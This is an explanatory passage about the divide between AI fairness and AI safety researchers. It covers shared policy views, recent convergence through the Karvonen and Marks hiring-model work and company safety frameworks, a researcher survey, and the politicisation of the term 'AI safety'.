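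Bristow and colleagues think that dividing researchers into two camps is part of the problem. People who agree about the risk of extinction disagree about whether companies should release their models' weights, whether AI firms have too much power, and how much anyone can change the technology's course. The usual labels are misleading too, because "short-term" harms like discrimination will last a long time, and a wrongful arrest is a safety issue for the person arrested. Bristow and colleagues also find that both groups support many of the same policies and don't trust companies to regulate themselves. The groups' one deep disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control, and much of the argument about money and urgency follows from it.

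### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work has narrowed the gap. Karvonen and Marks used a method from alignment research to solve a problem from fairness research when they removed race and sex from a hiring model's internal activity. NVIDIA's 2025 safety framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review it, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. A new body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, holds a conference for both fairness and alignment researchers.

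For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues recruited most of their participants through that conference. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about studies that collect evidence directly from people. Researchers of all kinds agreed that the field needs more of this evidence, and several with technical backgrounds criticised their own colleagues for relying on a single score. But technical researchers valued such studies less than others did and worked across disciplines less often. The gap is probably wider among researchers who don't attend a conference designed to bring the two groups together.

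The essay on the term "AI safety" describes how the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry came to treat safety as a form of "wokeness", which let them dismiss concerns about bias and extinction together. This gave fairness and safety researchers a common opponent, but it also gave safety researchers a reason to keep their distance from fairness. Some organisations began to speak of "AI security" instead of "AI safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

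Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests could be the main causes of open hostility between the two fields, but they did not study them. Counting papers can't show whether funding is a main cause, because a grant-maker that supports only one kind of work influences what researchers write long before a conference accepts it. Roytburg and Miller note that the new association's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.
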